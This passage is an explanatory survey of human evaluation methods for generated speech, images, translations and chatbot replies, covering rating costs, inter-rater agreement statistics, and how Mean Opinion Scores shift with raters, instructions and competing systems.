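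A limited budget can also restrict how much of each output people check. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a contest between systems that answer questions and cite their sources. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and the organisers could not afford to have people read them all. They chose to cover more topics and had the judges check only the first passage cited for each sentence, so 19 useless citations after a good first one would not lower a system's score.

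### The price of a listening test

Small speech tests are cheap. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) collected nine ratings for each of 200 clips from three synthetic voices and a human speaker. They split the clips into questionnaires of 20 and paid 90 cents for each completed one. The 90 questionnaires cost $81, or 4.5 cents a rating, not counting any platform fees.

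Nine people on another marketplace each earned $10 for rating all 200 clips, which took 32 to 52 minutes on average, depending on the instructions. Their 1,800 ratings cost $90 in total, about the same as one of the tests with the 90-cent questionnaires, which had 90 participants. If the raters are equally careful, the larger group should give a more reliable average.

If voting on a pair of clips costs twice as much as rating a single clip, detecting a 56% win rate costs about $66 and detecting a 51% win rate costs about $2,400. These figures are for fully independent votes, which a real test wouldn't have, so it would cost more.

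These small sums add up in larger benchmarks. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million ratings at the voice company Hume AI for *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. At 4.5 cents each, a million ratings would cost $45,000. The team used 785,679 of the ratings to score text-to-speech systems on qualities such as expressiveness and reliability, with three raters per clip. They used more than 160,000 to refine the benchmark, for example by finding and removing redundant tests.

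### HYPE: an attempt at cheap, repeatable tests

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues at Stanford (2019) tried to make human evaluation of generated images cheap enough to be routine. In *HYPE*, they had people look at pictures one at a time and say whether each was real or generated.

The first test used a method from the psychology of perception. A rater sees a picture for between a tenth of a second and a full second, then judges whether it is real or fake. The next picture appears for less time after a correct answer and for more time after a mistake, until the test reaches the shortest time in which the rater can still tell the difference. With 30 raters spending an hour each, this cost about $360 per image generator.

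The simpler version has no time limit. Each rater judges 50 real and 50 generated pictures, and the score is the share they get wrong, so 50% means they are guessing. It takes ten minutes per person and costs about $60 per generator. Both versions rank the face generators in the same order.

To make the results repeatable, the researchers required raters to pass a test on 100 other pictures, then paid them two cents for each correct answer after that. They also calculated the margins of error by resampling whole raters, the method that Camp and colleagues later recommended for speech. The scores followed one generator's progress during training, rising from 29.5% to 45.9% and then 50.3% at three successive stages.

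Still, $60 buys only a rough measurement. On a collection of high-resolution faces, the same generator scored 27.6% with one sampling setting and 19.0% with another. With margins of error like those in that test, 30 raters per generator can reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. The price is also low because a rater can judge in six seconds whether a face looks real. Judging whether a long report is correct takes longer, so it costs more.

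Zhou and colleagues set up a website where developers could submit generators for scoring, and hoped to extend the method to text, music and video. In December 2025, their competition page still covered only two collections of face photographs, both standard in 2019.

The service has ended, but *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) used its design as a template to test 41 sets of generated images. The study doubled the number of pictures per person and added 40 practice pictures. In all, 1,036 people gave 207,000 answers. Each person typically took about 15 minutes and was paid £7.60 an hour, for a total of roughly £2,000. The researchers then used the results to check automatic measures. The most popular measure underrated diffusion models, the type of generator that fooled people most often, and replacing the image-recognition network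 inside it largely fixed the problem. Developers could then use the improved measure on each new version of a model without hiring anyone.

### Expert time

Careful judgments of complicated work take much longer. In the Russian translation study described earlier, professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes marking the errors in each segment. Assuming a translator costs $40 an hour, each segment costs $4.20, nearly a hundred times the price of a speech rating. Marking 500 segments from each of two systems would take 105 hours and cost $4,200. Hurrying the translators would save money, but they would probably miss many errors, as WMT's faster raters did.

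Judging a full piece of professional work takes even longer. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on realistic tasks from many occupations, experts took over an hour on average to compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an average of 109 minutes, for tasks that take an expert 404 minutes to do. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so judging the work took about 24 times as long as generating it.

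The open part of GDPval has 220 tasks. Comparing two systems once on each task would take about 400 hours and, at an assumed $60 an hour, cost $24,000. That many comparisons would reliably detect only a win rate of about 61% or more. Detecting a win rate half as far above 50% would take about 1,600 hours and cost $96,000.

The table shows how long raters would need for 731 judgments of each kind.

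| Judgment | Time for one | Time for 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture is real (HYPE) | 6 seconds | 1.2 hours |
| How natural a speech clip sounds (Chiang and colleagues) | 10–16 seconds | 2–3 hours |
| Errors in a translated segment, WMT raters | 34 seconds | 7 hours |
| Errors in a translated segment, careful professionals | 6.3 minutes | 77 hours |
| Which piece of professional work is better (GDPval) | 109 minutes | 1,330 hours |

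### Testing every version

Even cheap tests become expensive when a team repeats them throughout development. Suppose a company makes synthetic voices in ten languages and wants separate results for five kinds of text, such as news and dialogue. To detect a 55% win rate over the previous version in all 50 combinations, it needs about 52,500 votes. At 9 cents each, they cost about $4,700. If the company tests a new version every week, it will spend about $250,000 a year. But a week's work may well produce only a 52% win rate, and weekly tests that can detect so small a gain would cost about $1.5 million a year.

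Running so many tests also produces false alarms. If a new version is no better or worse than the last, about 2.5 of the 50 comparisons will show a significant difference by chance. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.1% would make even one false alarm unlikely, but it would double the number of votes needed.

Besides money, a team needs time to recruit a large and varied group of listeners and to control the conditions in which they listen, as Yang and colleagues point out. A developer may save a new version of a model every few hours during training, long before listeners could finish judging the last one. Most teams therefore use automatic measures day to day and reserve human evaluation for important decisions, or combine a few human ratings with many automatic ones.

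A team can also wait and test several improvements together. Suppose ten successive versions each beat the previous one 51% of the time. Confirming any one of these steps would take about 26,000 votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the tenth new version would beat the original about 60% of the time, and 263 votes would be enough to confirm that. The team would know that the voice had improved, but not which of the ten changes had helped or whether one had made it worse.

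## How much do raters agree with one another?

The number of ratings a test needs also depends on how much the raters differ. If all listeners gave a clip the same grade, one listener would be enough. In published studies, agreement ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance. Part of that range comes from the statistic used to measure agreement and the outputs being rated, rather than from the raters.

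### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It does not correct for agreement by chance, so two people who approve or reject outputs by flipping coins will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

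Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. To calculate $P_e$, an analyst assumes that each rater accepts as many outputs as they really did but picks them at random.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs and agree on 84 of them.

| | Each accepts 50 | Each accepts 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 42 | 82 |
| Both reject | 42 | 2 |
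| Only one accepts | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Two raters who each accept 90 of 100 outputs at random would typically agree on 82 of them, both accepting 81 and both rejecting 1. The raters here agreed on 84, which is hardly better than chance. Each rejected ten outputs, but only two of those were the same, so they barely agreed on which outputs were bad.

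Kappa can also be hard to interpret when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items for a chatbot benchmark. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa is 0, because two people accepting pairs at those rates would be expected to agree 99.5% of the time by chance. One rejection is too few to show whether the two would recognise the same faulty pairs.

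In such cases, some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates. AC1 is 0.80 for the right-hand column above, but that figure hides the disagreement about which outputs to reject. Publishing the counts is safer than relying on either statistic.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters accept an output and one rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees. The average of these shares over all items replaces $P_o$, and the raters' pooled answers determine $P_e$.

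Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. The analyst decides how much each disagreement counts. For categories, any difference counts as 1. For grades, analysts often square the difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

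The way an analyst measures the difference between grades can change Krippendorff's alpha a lot. Suppose two raters give four clips the grades 4 and 5, 3 and 3, 2 and 1, and 5 and 4. Alpha is 0.81 if the analyst uses squared differences, but 0.16 if the analyst treats the grades as unordered categories.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

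$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{severity variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

If the three variances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.30. Another version leaves out the variance in rater severity and gives 0.38. It suits tests in which every rater judges every system, because severity then cancels out.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, and Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, offer guidance on choosing a statistic, which comes down to this:

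| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Categories, two raters | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, three or more raters, equally many ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered grades, two raters | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Any scale, any number of raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores on a continuous scale | Intraclass correlation |

### Agreement in recent studies

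In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues had three linguists check synthetic speech clips for ten kinds of fault. The researchers had planted the faults and favoured clips on which the linguists agreed when balancing the set, so agreement on ordinary clips would probably be lower. In *ParsVoice* (2025), 22 volunteers graded a Persian synthetic voice. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) covers several kinds of translated speech, including podcasts and dubbed video.

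In *LogiStory* (2026), thirty people judged series of pictures that tell a story. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three people per image looked for the values it expressed. For *AVGen-Bench*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to judge generated videos with sound.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) assigned three professional translators to each text. They deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart.

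Three studies asked people to choose between texts written by language models. *AttuneBench* (2026) and *SocialArena* (2026) collected preferences between chatbots from three raters each. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

| What raters judged | Statistic | Agreement | Study |
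|---|---|---|---|
| *Speech* | | | |
| Stress on the right syllable | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | Bamgbose and colleagues |
| Expressiveness | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | Bamgbose and colleagues |
| Naturalness | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | *ParsVoice* |
| Likeness to the target voice | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | *ParsVoice* |
| Translated podcasts | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.89–1.00 | *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* |
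| Dubbed video | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68–0.85 | *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* |
| *Images and video* | | | |
| Story logic in a series of pictures | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | *LogiStory* |
| Aesthetic appeal of the pictures | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | *LogiStory* |
| Values that a picture expresses | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 or 0.62 | *Whose Values Are Generated?* |
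| Speech in a video | Cohen's kappa | 0.93 | Zhou, Lai and colleagues |
| Musical pitch in a video | Weighted kappa | 0.32 | Zhou, Lai and colleagues |
| *Translation* | | | |
| Better translation, seen one at a time | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22–0.23 | Song and colleagues |
| Better translation, seen side by side | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24–0.36 | Song and colleagues |
| *Chatbots and reports* | | | |
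| Preferred chatbot | Cohen's kappa | −0.02 to 0.23 | *AttuneBench* |
| Preferred chatbot | All three raters agree | 39% | *SocialArena* |
| Better research report | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* |

Raters tend to agree more on narrow questions with a checkable answer than on matters of taste. For example, the experts who compared research reports agreed more on law and regulation (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

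The *SocialArena* figure is not corrected for chance. *SocialArena* notes that three people who picked evenly among the four possible answers would all agree only 6% of the time, but raters rarely use all answers equally. On average, a pair of raters agreed on about 57% of items. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 if the four answers were equally common, and 0.34 if two of them made up 40% of the answers each and the other two 10% each.

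The most thorough recent evidence comes from translation. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) examined several large sets of professional ratings, one of them covering 70 language pairs. Alpha was below 0.667 almost everywhere. Raters agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, which is a growing problem because good systems now differ mainly in their minor errors.

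### What counts as good agreement?

Papers often describe agreement as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which a score from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

Other researchers set different thresholds. An alpha of 0.62, the higher figure for values in pictures, is substantial on that scale, but Krippendorff's usual standard requires 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test plan for synthetic speech in Pashto, sets a target of anything above 0.6, which 0.62 would meet. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that 0.667 is a realistic requirement for detailed translation ratings.

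Small samples also make it harder to tell which category a result belongs in. For emotional tone, the linguists in the speech study reached an alpha of 0.60 on 46 clips, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.77, so the true value could be anywhere from "fair" to "substantial".

Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. The alpha of 0.60 for aesthetic appeal in *LogiStory* covers eight methods of making picture stories, some of which produce similar images. When the researchers compared only four more distinct methods, alpha rose to 0.86. The formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC) shows why this happens. If all outputs are about equally good, the variance between items is close to zero, and so is the ICC, however careful the raters are.

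Agreement is also low when all outputs are bad. Zhou, Lai and colleagues think raters agreed little on musical pitch because every video system was terrible at it, so the ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale.

For translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, Almaghout and colleagues found an inter-rater alpha above 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters gave these zero, as instructed. The high alpha shows that raters could recognise the wrong variety of Arabic, but they might still disagree about the quality of good translations.

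### Why raters disagree

Disagreement can be random, as when a careless rater makes mistakes on unpredictable items, or systematic, as when a strict rater applies a strict standard to every item. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes by whether they come from the material, the task or the raters, and notes that they can combine, as when vague instructions leave more room for personal taste.

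Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to address, if the team can find it. Almaghout and colleagues compared two rounds of ratings for translations into Hindi and Thai, and alpha was near or below zero. A language model's ratings agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of them. If the texts had been the problem, the model's ratings should have agreed similarly poorly with both rounds.

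Even careful raters disagree when instructions are unclear. In the study of values in pictures, alpha was 0.62 when reviewers took their evidence from the image itself and 0.44 when they worked from the written scenario behind it. A pilot can reveal such problems. Before their main test, Bamgbose and colleagues had the linguists rate 50 clips, discussed the disagreements with them and revised the guidelines.

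Some items have more than one reasonable answer. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) gives the example of someone who is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent, which could mean yes or no. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two collections of chatbot preferences. In some of these disagreements, the request was ambiguous, and the two replies answered different valid readings of it.

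Raters can see the same differences between outputs and still disagree because one grades more harshly. If one rater gives four clips the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly, but alpha is only 0.71. Researchers who report only a correlation will miss this disagreement.

Removing an unusually severe rater increases agreement, but it can also mean losing data. When Song and colleagues left out one Chinese–English translator who marked far more errors than the others, they had to drop every segment that translator had worked on, which cut the material from 377 segments to 220. Unusual severity may also be a sign of care, as it seems to have been for the professionals in the Russian study described earlier.

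Finally, people like different things. The disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* often concerned how a reply was organised or which of two refusals was better. In *AttuneBench*, the two raters who agreed least were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. They chose the same chatbot 49% of the time. Three raters are far too few to tell whether age, sex, health or personality explains their disagreement.

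### Noise or information?

Many researchers treat disagreement among raters as noise. In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a collection of rated AI images, three people scored how well each image matched its description. If their scores differed by two points or more, the team collected three more ratings. Other projects take a majority vote, let raters discuss each case until they agree, or discard items they disagree on.

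Treating disagreement between raters as a sign of error makes sense when there is one right answer. Kraus and Kroll give the example of counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. If two people get different counts, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Plank argues that much disagreement between raters is not error, and calls it "human label variation". She cites a study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, which found that they could plausibly disagree on at least 20% of the items. Combining such answers into a single label hides the disagreement.

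Averaging has the same effect. If five people give a chatbot's joke a 1 and five give it a 5, its average is 3, the same as if all ten had given it a 3. A developer might want to keep the divisive joke for users who enjoy that kind of humour, but can't tell from the average that such users exist.

Plank thinks discarding disputed items is no better. It wastes data, and models trained only on undisputed items can perform worse. She asks researchers to publish each rater's answers and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the raters.

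She accepts that some disagreement is error, and that separating it from real variation is an unsolved problem. A split vote alone is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion. If three people answer yes-or-no questions that all have clear answers, and each gets a random 10% wrong, they will split two to one on 27% of the questions.

Kraus and Kroll reject treating every answer as equally valid. They want researchers to reduce errors with training, short sessions and clear instructions, and then decide how to handle the remaining disagreement based on the task. If the task draws on people's own beliefs and experiences, such as judging whether a text is sexist, researchers should keep the disagreement and analyse it.

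They also warn against writing ever more detailed rules to make raters agree. They retell the story of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. The raters did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which many viewers would probably have disputed.

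The two positions conflict less once a team knows what it will use the ratings for. A team choosing one voice for a satnav may need only the average preference, but a team checking whether a reply offends a minority of users needs the individual answers. That team also needs enough raters per item to tell a real minority from a few mistakes, and some evidence that the same people would answer the same way again.

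### Reliable averages from unreliable raters

An average can be reliable even when individual raters are not. If $r$ is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the average of eight raters has a reliability of 2.4/3.1, or 0.77. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters.

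*ParsVoice* is a real example. Its researchers used a related statistical model to estimate how reliable the average of seven listeners was.

| Quality | Alpha between listeners | Reliability of the average of seven | Spearman–Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Intelligibility | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Likeness to the target voice | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The prediction is close, even though it treats alpha as the single-rater reliability, which is only approximately right. By the same formula, judging likeness with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 24 listeners per clip.

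Low agreement between individual raters doesn't put a low limit on what a model can learn from them. In the study of research reports, two experts agreed on 71% of pairs, and the researchers treat this as a practical upper limit for models trained on the experts' preferences. The limit is higher if a model has to predict the majority vote of three experts. A single expert matches that vote, which includes their own, on about 86% of pairs.

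The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so it does not account for a bias they share, such as crowd workers' trust in authoritative answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. A shared bias may even raise the reliability that researchers report.

### Ranking translation systems

A team that wants to rank systems can average over many items instead of collecting many ratings of each one. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how well this works, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators made at Google's request. The translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including human translations. Three translators judged each text with the same error-marking method that Freitag and colleagues used.

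The researchers ranked the systems separately for each translator and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

| Kendall's tau between two translators | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings from a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Rankings from all documents that both had judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two translators put about 65% of the pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.85 means about 93%. The English–Chinese translators thus disagreed more than the English–German translators about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall. One possible reason is that two English–Chinese translators shared about 90 documents, while two English–German translators who worked on the same texts shared only about 25 or 50, so their individual tendencies had less opportunity to average out.

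To compare ways of organising an evaluation, the researchers drew many smaller studies from the collection and measured how often one study confirmed another:

$$\text{stable ranking probability} = \frac{\text{ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first}}{\text{all ordered pairs of studies}}$$

The second study confirms the first if every system that was significantly better than another in the first study also scores better than it in the second, even if the second difference is not significant. If the first study finds 20 significant differences and the second reverses one of them, the pair of studies counts as a failure. The researchers wanted a strict measure because some systems were so far apart that almost any study would rank them correctly, and these easy cases dominated less strict measures such as the average tau.

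Their firmest advice is to have the same rater judge every system's translation of a given text. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations to raters at random. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different texts, also helped, though generally less. This cancels out a rater's overall severity, but not a specific dislike, such as of a certain style in news reports.

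With a fixed budget, rating more documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Adjusting every rater's scores to the same average and spread also helped, but mostly in studies that ignored the other advice. Giving raters equal shares of the work made the English–German rankings more stable, but very unequal shares did so for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

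Seeing two translations at once can also make a single rater more consistent. Song and colleagues measured how consistently translators marked errors that occurred in both of two Chinese–English translations. Consistency was 27% when the translators saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw the two side by side.

Riley and colleagues tested only expert raters judging translations, with at most three ratings per text, so other evaluations may need a different design. They also point out that a stable ranking is not necessarily correct. If one translator with unusual taste judged everything, repeating the study with the same translator might well give the same ranking, but other readers might disagree with it.

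## Would a second study give the same result?

Riley and colleagues tested how well translation rankings repeat by drawing many small studies from a single collection of ratings, so all the studies shared the same pool of translators, instructions and group of systems. A team checking somebody else's result usually has to recruit different people, often words the question differently, and may compare the system with newer systems. In published experiments, such changes have moved a Mean Opinion Score (MOS) by a full point for the same audio.

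### The same clips, different raters

Some of the prices given earlier come from listening tests by Chiang and colleagues, who wanted to find out how much the results depend on details that papers leave out. They took 50 sentences, each read by a human speaker and by three well-known speech systems (FastSpeech 2, Tacotron 2 and VITS). Every test used the same clips, and the researchers changed only who listened or what they asked the listeners.

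Many of the tests ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In the table, a "good record" means that a worker had completed at least 1,000 tasks and clients had approved at least 95% of the worker's submissions.

| Raters or instructions | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MTurk, by screening* | | | | |
| Anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
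| Good record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Good record and passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| *MTurk, good record, by country* | | | | |
| United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| United Kingdom | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| *Other sources of raters* | | | | |
| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Students at the researchers' university | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |
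| *Prolific, United States, by instructions* | | | | |
| Scale labels only | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Each label explained in terms of naturalness | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate the distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Naturalness, with a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

MTurk workers with a good record gave VITS and the human speaker the same score. A team that ran only this test could have announced that its voice was as natural as a person's. On Prolific, another marketplace, American raters scored VITS one point below the human speaker.

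The researchers suspected that a good record on MTurk doesn't show that a worker can tell human speech from synthetic speech. They played 90 workers with good records ten pairs of clips, one human and one synthetic, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human recordings, and only 29 chose them more than seven times out of ten. That is still far more than the about five expected if all 90 had guessed, so the pool contained some careful listeners among many who were careless or couldn't tell the difference.

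When only those 29 could take part, Tacotron 2 went from slightly below FastSpeech 2 to 0.34 points above it, and all the differences between the synthetic voices became statistically significant. Selecting people who prefer human recordings is bound to widen the gap between human and synthetic speech, but it does much less to explain why Tacotron 2 overtook FastSpeech 2. More likely, inattentive workers' ratings had obscured a difference that attentive workers could hear.

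The workers' location also mattered. British workers rated VITS 0.54 points below the human speaker, while Indian workers rated it only 0.05 points below. Chiang and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including regional differences in English, tolerance of unnatural speech and the headphones people own. MTurk also doesn't let researchers control how many clips one person rates, so a few workers may have dominated some of these tests.

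The last four rows don't establish that the instructions alone can change the winner, because each version of the instructions went to a different group of nine people. VITS came first when raters saw only the scale labels, second when the labels described naturalness, and last when raters also had a list of things to consider. The earlier Prolific test used the same question as the second version, and the only stated difference was that the later raters had to be native speakers of English. VITS led Tacotron 2 by 0.10 in one test and trailed it by 0.09 in the other, so two panels of nine can evidently differ that much without any change in the wording.

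The jump to 3.98 for VITS when raters judged distortion is too large to dismiss in this way. The scores don't contradict each other, because a voice can be free of distortion and still have odd intonation. But researchers may publish either figure as a "MOS". In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and often couldn't tell whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality.

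Chiang and colleagues found at least three different rankings of the three systems across their tests. They don't say which is right, because they had no independent measure of the true order. Their only advice to other researchers is to report every detail of the test.

### The same clips, different competitors

A clip's score also depends on what else the raters hear. Raters tend to spread their scores across the whole scale, even when the clips differ little in quality. Because of this range-equalizing bias, raters who hear only good voices may still call the weakest one bad.

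If raters stretched the scale completely, the worst system in a test would always score 1 and the best 5. A system of quality $q$, in a test where quality runs from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$, would score

$$1 + 4\times\frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

If raters stretched their scores to fill a 1-to-5 scale, a system whose quality is 3.6 on a fixed scale would score 3.8 among systems that range from 1.5 to 4.5, and 1.4 among systems that range from 3.5 to 4.5. Real raters stretch their scores only partway. If they settled halfway between the fixed and stretched scores, the system would get 3.7 in the first test and 2.5 in the second. A rival that is 0.2 better on the fixed scale would then lead by 0.23 points in the first test and 0.5 in the second, so stretching also makes small differences look large.

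Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect on real listeners. They started from a test in which people had graded 187 systems from more than a decade of research, including some natural speech. They then reused the clips in four new tests, with the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. All 200 listeners were native English speakers, and nobody took part twice.

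In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems had received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, many did. One system, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge (a regular speech synthesis contest), lost 1.28 points. The largest drop in each of the other three tests was between 0.89 and 1.11 points.

Some of that fall could be due to chance. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top systems by their old scores, and a system that ranked high partly because of generous raters would drop on any retest. But each old score averaged ratings from 304 different listeners, so chance should account for only about a tenth of a point. Listeners also still gave high grades more often than low ones, so they didn't stretch the scale all the way, which suggests that they kept some sense of absolute quality.

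The narrower tests also separated the best systems more clearly. The table covers the same 11 systems (55 pairs) in all five tests.

| Systems in the test | Significant differences among the top 11 | Kendall's tau with the original order |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 11 | 0.66 |
| 46 | 17 | 0.48 |
| 23 | 25 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.24 |

A tau of 0.24 means that only about 62% of the pairs kept their order. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order in every test. The low tau is therefore weak evidence of a failure to repeat, because the pairs that switched had not differed significantly in the original test.

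The rise from 2 significant differences to 25 is probably somewhat exaggerated. In the smallest test, 24 people each rated every system 16 times, and the statistical test treated those ratings as independent. Camp and colleagues showed that this makes results look more certain than they are. The objection applies less to the test with 93 systems, which found 11 differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original.

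Cooper and Yamagishi end by noting that reported scores have fallen for Tacotron 2, one of the systems that Chiang and colleagues used. Its developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018 and described its quality as close to natural speech. A 2020 study gave it 4.20, and a 2022 study gave it 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these figures are not validly comparable, because the studies differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, software and even the steps of the scale. They suggest only that range-equalizing bias may have contributed to the drop, since researchers kept testing Tacotron 2 against better systems. The tests by Chiang and colleagues support the warning. The same Tacotron 2 clips scored anywhere from 2.87 to 3.73 in those tests, although the rival systems stayed the same.

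Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Back to the Future*. They retested the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern systems. The old systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. Their order stayed the same, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, apparently because the better voices had pushed the old systems' scores close together at the bottom of the scale.

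The same three researchers later ran four more experiments on the 2013 material. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them work, a system's MOS changed when the test included weaker or stronger systems. The MOS therefore works as a relative score, although most people read it as an absolute one.

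### Crowding at the top of the scale

A five-point scale also limits how well raters can separate very good voices, because a rater who has given one voice a 5 can't give a better one a 6. This mattered little when synthetic speech was plainly artificial, but Yang and colleagues describe today's best systems as often indistinguishable from human speakers. Scores then bunch near those of the human recordings, hiding real differences between the systems.

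The labels make the problem worse. Earlier research cited in *MUSHRA-1S* found that "bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of quality than the labels in between, so two voices can both be rated "excellent" and still differ audibly. This may be why MUSHRA could tell strong systems apart when the 1-to-5 scale could not.

Automatic predictors have similar trouble because they learn from such scores. Cooper and Yamagishi report that entrants in the VoiceMOS Challenge, a contest between programs that predict listeners' grades, predicted the scores of poor clips easily but had more difficulty with middling and good ones. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a separate track added in response, which "zoomed in" on high-quality systems much as Cooper and Yamagishi had.

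A test that includes only strong systems can show which of them is better, but it will lower their scores and make those scores even less comparable with scores from other tests.

### What anchors and pairwise tests repair

One remedy is to give the scale fixed points, as MUSHRA does with a real recording and a deliberately spoiled clip called an anchor. Le Maguer and colleagues recommend MUSHRA until there is a better method, but it doesn't remove the bias completely. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed depending on whether the other clips were mostly good or mostly bad, even though the anchors stayed the same.

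*MUSHRA-1S* tries to close this gap by having raters hear only one system at a time, always beside the same anchor and the same real recording. Researchers can then collect scores over months without new systems affecting them. In one experiment with four speech-compression programs, the results were within 0.53 points of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test, on a 100-point scale.

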